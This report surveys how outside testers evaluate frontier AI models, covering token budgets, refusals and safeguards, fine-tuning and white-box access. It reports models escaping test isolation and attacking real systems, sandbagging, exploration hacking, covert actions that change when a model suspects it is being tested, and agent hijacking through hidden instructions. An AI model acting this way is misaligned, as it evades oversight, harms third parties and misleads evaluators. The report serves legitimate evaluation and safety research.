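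| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Whole endpoint (2 million per minute) | Half the endpoint (1 million per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 billion | 3.5 days | 6.9 days |
| 50 million | 50 billion | 17 days | 35 days |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 35 days | 69 days |

These are calendar days, assuming that the endpoint runs day and night and that every attempt uses its full budget. Successful attempts usually stop early, which saves time, but crashes and repeated runs add time. A new checkpoint midway through the test could double the total.

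With one week and half the endpoint, this tester could run the full set of tasks at 10 million tokens per attempt. With the same access, it could make only 100 attempts at 100 million tokens each, such as five at each of 20 tasks. Running the full set at that level would take more than 20 business days, even if the tester had the whole endpoint.

Real testers face similar choices. Axios reports that researchers often share one rate-limited endpoint with other testers, quickly reach their usage caps and can't run large or thorough evaluations before the release. Axios gives no figures for these limits, so it is unclear how typical the invented example is.

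A higher rate limit lets a tester run more attempts at the same time, but it doesn't necessarily make each attempt faster, because the model has to finish one step before it can start the next. In Epoch AI's mathematics tests in 2026, one successful attempt took 84 hours of working time.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Those tests show how results can change when the same organisation spends more on the same model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, most of them from Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

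A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then tried again with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures, and the compute cost more than $220,000 in total.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
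| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model seems able to solve the two conjectures from the official run comfortably. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so those three would have counted as failures in the official run no matter how many times Epoch repeated it. The model also needed some luck on two of the three, solving each in one of three attempts.

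Repeated attempts didn't help with most of the conjectures. Epoch made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the 61, between two and five at each, and the model solved none of them. Across all 61, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every conjecture had been equally difficult, three attempts at each would have solved about 12. The model solved only five, because its successes were concentrated on a few conjectures. This comparison is approximate because Epoch varied the budgets and set-ups.

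Even the official budget was hard to control. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost up to $300 at the actual prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of conjecture 1. This correction doesn't account for how the model might have worked differently if it had known its true remaining budget. They gave the cost of the official run as roughly $20,000, but 65 failed attempts at the actual prices would have cost at least $35,000.

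Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, so the result of 2 of 68 was a poor guide to what AI developers could achieve on these problems within two months. The count of 17 includes solutions by anyone, with any method, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would have solved that many with a larger budget.

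### Who pays for the tokens

Developers often supply the tokens for outside tests. METR says on its website that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It doesn't list how many tokens each company provides or what they would cost at normal prices, so outsiders can't tell whether the tokens would be enough for a large test.

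Some useful tests are fairly cheap. In the March 2026 study, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that average, 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. For a funded tester, the rate limit may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, and free tokens don't help if the tester can't use them before the release. But harder tasks and more expensive models can raise the cost considerably, as the Erdős tests show.

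Token credits also don't pay for new tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy them on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Much less is known about what developers spend on their own tests, though some publish partial figures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives average costs per attempt for one cyber benchmark, and an update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. AISI found in March 2026 that developers and testers did not consistently report their token limits.

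Developers' most impressive results can be especially hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their mathematical breakthroughs. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* says OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many problems it failed to solve or what those attempts cost. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between an internal and an external result comes from the budget.

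### Attackers with little money

A small budget may be the right one if the likely attacker has little money, because a test with a huge budget would then exaggerate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues agree that low-budget results are informative about misuse by people with few resources, while high-budget results show what well-funded groups could do.

But a large token budget can cost little money. An attacker with $100 could have paid for about ten of AISI's average attempts at 50 million tokens. A tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens is assuming an attacker with much less than $100 to spend.

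Attackers can also try again after failing, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On two of its challenges, a model usually failed, but many criminals could afford the average cost of a success. On the first, which involved misused cryptography, the model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. On the second, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts and a success cost $965.

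A tester may have to spend more than the average attacker to find such a rare success. With a success rate of 1.7%, ten attempts would all fail 84% of the time. The tester would need about 175 attempts, costing roughly $670, for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 100 attackers each tried once, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

Cost per success is less useful when a failed attack has serious consequences. A state-backed group that targets a well-defended system may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so its chance of success on each attempt matters more than the price. Such a group could also afford far more tokens per attempt than most outside tests allow.

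The argument for a small budget is strongest when testers state which attacker they have in mind and set the limit in dollars. They would also need to update the limit as prices fall. Irregular recommends that testers who report an unsolved task state how much they spent on it, since a failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

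## Testing with and without safeguards

A large token budget is of no use if the model refuses the task. The safeguards that developers build in to keep people from getting dangerous help can also keep a tester from finding out whether the model could give it.

### What can hide a capability

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests, so it refuses them wherever it runs. It may also refuse only partly, by answering in general terms or suggesting a safer task.

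Classifiers are separate from the model, so the developer can switch them off for one tester without changing the model itself.

A tester's result may depend on the type of account it used, because a company may ban users who set off too many warnings or give trusted users more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive model that OpenAI offers only to vetted cybersecurity companies and researchers. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

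### Which version to test

Testers can work with three versions of a model, which provide different information:

| Version | Safeguards still in place | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, with classifiers off | None, or almost none | What someone could do with the model after getting past every safeguard |
| Same model as the public gets, with classifiers off | Refusal training | What the model does when only its own training holds it back |
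| Released product | All | What an ordinary user can get |

Testing the helpful-only model is most relevant if an attacker might steal the model or find a reliable jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around refusals. Testing with the classifiers switched off shows how well refusal training works by itself. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra this way and noted that they measure only one layer of protection.

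Some weaknesses only show up in the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. Tests of a helpful-only model through an API would probably have missed the flaws, because they were in the software around the model. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

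UK AISI had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave it helpful-only model variants and safeguard prototypes, and switched off selected protections so that UK AISI could examine parts of the system separately. For example, if a tester combines a classifier with a helpful-only model, any harmful answer that gets through is a failure of the classifier.

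OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts. This made the work faster, so the results overstate how easily a real attacker could do the same. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked against all the safeguards, and set off many warnings in the process. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

### The arithmetic of refusals

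Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks. The model refuses 50 and solves 35 of the other 50. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score is 35%.

Without refusals, the model might have failed all 50 refused tasks, which would leave its score at 35%, or solved all 50, which would raise it to 85%. Testers often report a "refusal-corrected" score, which leaves out the refused tasks. Here it is 35 out of 50, or 70%. This score is a good estimate of what the model could do without refusals only if the refused tasks resemble the others.

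For a success rate *s* and a refusal rate *r*, both as shares of all tasks:

- lowest possible success rate without refusals: *s*
- highest possible success rate without refusals: *s* + *r*
- refusal-corrected score: *s* / (1 − *r*)

Models don't refuse tasks at random, so a score corrected for refusals can still be wrong. It will be too high if the model refuses the most dangerous tasks and those are also the hardest, and it may be too low if the model refuses easy questions because they mention a dangerous virus. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible scores, because its width equals the refusal rate. To narrow it, the tester has to reduce refusals, for instance by rewording the prompts or getting a version of the model that refuses less.

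The upper limit also depends on the tester recognising every refusal. A model might refuse by giving a deliberately vague answer, which the tester would count as an ordinary failure. In the example, the model failed 15 of the tasks it appeared to attempt. If 10 of those were hidden refusals, its success rate without refusals could be as high as 95%.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the API's biology filter, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training. SecureBio ran four sets of questions on the later checkpoint:

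| Test | Subject | Score | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

Refusals could hardly have affected the first three scores. The virology score was the highest SecureBio had measured for any model. The checkpoint also outperformed the human experts on all four tests, except one who had answered only two of the World Class Biology questions.

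The comparison with Claude Opus 4 is much less clear, because Opus 4 refused too many questions for the results to show which model knows more. It refused over half of the molecular biology test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If it had refused exactly half and scored 57% on the rest, its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 28.5% to 78.5%. It refused over 90% of the pathogen test. If it had refused exactly 90% and scored 65% on the rest, the range would be 6.5% to 96.5%.

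On a test of which biology questions a model refuses, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. But only GPT-5.4 had its classifiers on, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release.

Refusals were a bigger problem when SecureBio gave the checkpoint longer tasks with biology software. The checkpoint often refused on most of the nine tasks in SecureBio's ABLE test. It still earned points in some of these runs because it offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. In one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. That task has no corrected score because SecureBio's corrected scores exclude runs with refusals.

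The formula above needs a small change in such cases. If the 50 refused tasks in the earlier example had earned 10 points, the total score would rise to 45%, but the upper limit would still be 85%, because the refused tasks can contribute at most 50 points. Simply adding the refusal rate to the total score would wrongly give 95%.

Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours talking to the checkpoints. Refusals made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge in two of the biologists' fields. The biologists could sometimes weaken a refusal by making the request sound harmless, but SecureBio didn't test jailbreaks systematically and was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

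### Whether helpful-only results carry over

A helpful-only version would probably have avoided most of these refusals. But it is a different model from the one the public gets, so its scores may not apply to the public model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company makes helpful-only models through post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to requests. This training could weaken other skills, or the variant could lack later improvements to the main model.

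Testers can check for this by giving both versions tasks that neither refuses. For example, GPT-5.5 refused nothing on the virology test and scored about 52%. If a helpful-only version scored about the same, testers would have a reason to trust its results on the ABLE tasks that the ordinary checkpoint refused. A score of 40% would suggest that the helpful-only version understates the released model's knowledge. Anthropic used a similar check for its slower studies of Claude Opus 4.6. Matching scores are good evidence but not proof, because the two versions could still differ on the tasks that one of them refuses.

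The objection is weaker when the helpful-only model succeeds, because the developer has then already built a model with the skill. Refusal training may be all that keeps users of the released model from getting it to use that skill. Someone who stole the released model could try to remove its refusals through further training.

The objection is much stronger for tests of what a model is willing to do. Developers train the helpful-only version to accept any request, so its behaviour gives little evidence of whether the released model would agree to help with an attack. For these tests, it is better to switch off only the classifiers, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

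### Who received which version

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are public or ready for release, and it provides helpful-only models when a test requires them. For the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had experts try their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only model. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards in a joint exercise before GPT-5's release.

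OpenAI (2026) confirms that UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber classifiers off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off. OpenAI's account of that test doesn't mention whether the classifiers were on or off.

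| Date | Model | Outside tester | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants; selected safeguards and account bans off | OpenAI |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | Panel of experts | Helpful-only | OpenAI |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Cyber and biology testers | With and without safeguards | OpenAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Each other | Fewer safeguards | *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* |
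| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biology filter off | SecureBio |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Cyber classifiers off | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | No cyber safeguards | Anthropic |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Cyber classifiers off | The Next Web |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, a security testing company | Safeguards on | OpenAI |

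METR doesn't define "railfree". The word suggests a version with fewer guardrails, but it's unclear whether OpenAI removed the refusal training or only the filters. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also don't distinguish between the two versions.

Gray Swan needed the safeguards on because it was testing them. It measured how often hidden instructions in a web page or file could lead the model to do something harmful. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

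The list is incomplete, so the absence of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is not evidence that they never share such versions. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, but we can't tell from that alone which safeguards were on.

### Why developers hold these versions back

A model without safeguards is dangerous if someone who would misuse it gains access. OpenAI says that access to helpful-only models requires strict security, and its work with UK AISI in 2025 also required custom engineering. A small tester may not be able to meet the same security standards as a government institute.

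The model itself may also do damage during a test. For models as skilled at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wants safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, even during development. Anthropic notes that cyber tests reward a model for persisting and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers run them thousands of times. Over that many runs, even a rare mistake is likely to occur.

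These are good reasons for strict security, but they apply to developers too. OpenAI's models broke out of what it called a "highly isolated environment" and attacked Hugging Face during the company's own test without the usual classifiers. It is therefore hard to argue that tests without safeguards are too dangerous only when outsiders run them. How well the tester isolates and monitors the model matters more than whether the tester works for the developer.

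### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, outside testers discovered that models running with reduced safeguards had acted on real computer systems during cyber tests. At Irregular, a set-up mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI ran its exercise 122 times and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs.

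UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute halted related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most advanced models under review. It then began tightening its rules on internet access and adding monitoring that can stop a model as it acts.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its pre-release models, and briefly paused its internal ones too. On 31 August it announced that external tests had resumed. It has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

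- Run the model in an isolated environment, without internet access by default.
- Have the model try to escape from that environment under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Check that each task is solvable.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that breaks the rules.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

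On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, including how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. OpenAI did not announce new rules at that point.

Anthropic's practices should make outside tests safer, but they can also change the results. The escape attempts require the model that the tester is about to evaluate, so they use up part of an access window that may last only a week. A model without internet access may do worse than one that can download tools as a real attacker could. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

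Runs that a monitor stops early create the same problem as refusals, because the tester doesn't know whether the model would have succeeded by permitted means. If the monitor ends 5% of the runs, the success rate is uncertain by up to 5 percentage points. Checking that tasks are solvable, by contrast, makes the results more reliable, because the tester won't count failures on impossible tasks against the model.

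Clear rules in the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. In UK AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore seem worthwhile when the aim is to measure skill safely. But a tester who wants to know how a model behaves under vague instructions needs an environment where the model can't do any harm.

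UK AISI solved this problem for Astra by simulating everything outside the model, including the internet, so no real system was at risk. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the targets as fake, the results would be weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

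## Fine-tuning and access to model internals

A model can score below its actual ability even when it refuses nothing and every filter is off. It may not have learned the answer format the test requires, or earlier training may have suppressed the skill. It may also be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Better prompts sometimes solve these problems, but fine-tuning is a stronger method for testers who can use it.

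In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone who can produce good answers, while reinforcement learning only requires a reliable way to recognise them.

### Drawing out a skill or teaching a new one

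Fine-tuning can also teach a model something it couldn't do before, in which case the score no longer describes the model the tester received. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as already having a capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform the task well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the tester may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a dictionary.

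If training on a few examples raises a model's score on many different problems, the model probably had the skill already, because a few examples are unlikely to teach such a broad skill. But a few examples can also raise a score by teaching a trick. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them then won almost every time. The opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves.

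### Password-locked models

Nobody knows a real model's best possible score, so Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid a skill in models so that they would know how much performance there was to recover. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without the password and checked how close the scores came to those with the password.

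| Training without the password | Result |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, on tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred good demonstrations, on multiple-choice questions | Recovered most of it |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | Raised the score, but often left it far below the level with the password |
| Reinforcement learning on programming tasks | Recovered most of it if the locked model already solved enough tasks |
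| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Worked less well, because the locked model rarely found a correct solution |

Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. But these locks may be easier to remove than those in a real model. In another experiment, very small models trained from the start to hide the skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

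Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several techniques, including example answers in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning, on password-locked models. Jang, Falck and colleagues' *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that the methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best in that comparison. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that password-locked models are easy to unlock through both prompting and training. A method that succeeds on them may therefore fail on a model that hides its skills better.

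### Finding a model that holds back

In a real test, testers aren't told which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, simulated this with two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to identify the two that underperformed on certain tasks. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

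In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals, but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models, and it got two right.

The training worked better than this score suggests. A single demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' performance on that task. But the blue team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, and one sandbagger, Oak, held back only on a task of that kind. A later check showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. A tester with permission to fine-tune can still miss a hidden skill if the access period is too short.

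Training on other tasks didn't reveal Oak's hidden skill either, although it worked on the other sandbagging model, which held back on many tasks. Training against refusals didn't help with either model, so a helpful-only model could answer every question and still sandbag. *The Elicitation Game* had some success with fine-tuning, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used examples much closer to the test questions.

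Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It raised one harmless model's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, so the blue team wrongly continued to suspect that model. That mistake matters less to a tester who only wants to know how capable a model is. But the higher score can include newly learned skills. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, much less than fine-tuning did.

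### When reinforcement learning fails

Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, or for tasks where the model is better than any human. Reinforcement learning is then an obvious alternative, but it can only reinforce successes that occur. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. For example, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.08% chance of producing any success in a group of eight.

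A model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding good answers during training, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking. They trained models to do this on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and the models resisted while still performing well on related tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the hidden skills. These models resisted only because the researchers had trained them to. Some current frontier models reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, but that is still far from carrying out such a plan.

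Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning may help when nobody can check a model's answers reliably. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that this combination reliably got sandbagging models to perform well, even with weak supervision. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. The combination also fails if a model can tell training from real use, because the model can then perform well during training and hold back afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, so the method may work less well on long agentic tasks.

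Testers with full access can also change a model's activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in its main comparison, about as much as fine-tuning. It failed in three of four cases where one kind of reinforcement learning had spread the suppression across a whole written answer. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that a tester with the weight access these methods require could simply use supervised fine-tuning. For now, changing activations seems more useful for understanding how a model suppresses its capabilities than for raising its score.

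### Tests that tamper with the model

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, known as unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Several saved versions from each method, plus one public model, gave them 65 models to test. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

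The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The table shows four of the eight methods:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

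Tampering recovered 40 of the 44 points lost under Representation Rerouting, but the best prompt attack recovered only 2, so a tester who used only prompts might conclude that the method had removed almost all the knowledge. Some of the prompt attacks used the model's gradients, so a tester with only black-box access couldn't have run all of them.

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Since the examples came from biology papers, the model may have learned some new facts, but a single step probably couldn't have taught it enough to explain the gain. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the attacks best, but it left the model with poor general abilities and trouble writing fluently.

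These results can also help testers estimate what users might achieve with prompts that nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a set of unpublished prompt attacks from UK AISI on 60 models. All 65 came from the same small model, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

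### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. After release, anyone could download the model's weights and train it further, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

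For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal question sets. They also had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols so that the model could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and gave it a terminal with security tools. They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. A model reaches the biology threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

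| Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point above o3 on hard-to-find practical knowledge, below o3 on the others |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | Similar to o3 on average, and 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before training, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

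Training made a large difference in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Many of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, and the extra cyber training did little to fix these problems.

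Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of improving the cyber results. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps each gained no more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

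A better-resourced attacker might have got more out of the model, because the training sets were fairly small and the scaffolds simple. But Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

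### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed OpenAI's methodology but didn't repeat this training. The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about it. METR first received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had tried the method. OpenAI limited the review to proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the model.

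METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all models |
| Train on data more similar to ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Show how scores change with more computing power | Published a plot for one biology test |
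| State what resources the attacker would have | Described the attacker's skills, data and budget |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results after anti-refusal training alone |
| Explain what makes a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The partially addressed one may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted few of the other recommendations, which included further tests and a low-priority safeguard.

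ProtocolQA was important because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests. If OpenAI's criteria depended on ProtocolQA, an error in it could have changed the risk level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to raise the scores, but not whether the scores were low enough.

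The review improved the tests, but it couldn't show that OpenAI had carried out the training well. A poor choice of training settings, for instance, could have limited the model's performance without being obvious from the paper. Other groups could repeat the experiment once the weights were public, if they could afford the training, but by then it was too late to affect the release.

### What outside testers receive

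With a closed model, outsiders can't repeat such an experiment even after release unless the developer gives them access. The examples in the table cover very different degrees of control:

| Access | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, without log-probabilities or activations | Prompts, tools and repeated attempts | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A model that the developer has fine-tuned | Results after further training, though the developer controls the training | SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss-120b |
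| Editing the model's reasoning | A way to test whether suspicion of being tested changes behaviour | Apollo Research's joint project with OpenAI on o3 |
| Full weights | Any training, and any study of internals | Taylor and colleagues' game with open models |

Some companies let customers fine-tune certain models through an API. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so a tester can train the model without seeing its internals. But ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and Apollo Research was still asking for fine-tuning access as a minimum in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026). This suggests that outside testers don't usually get this access.

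Without fine-tuning, testers may still be able to prefill an answer, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that this can partly recover a hidden skill without demonstrations or training. Prefilling takes few resources, but it does not fully replace fine-tuning.

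### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo argues that evaluation awareness has made black-box tests unreliable for detecting deception. In its project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When the researchers inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These experiments required permission to edit the model's reasoning while the model was working.

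Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and written ones in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

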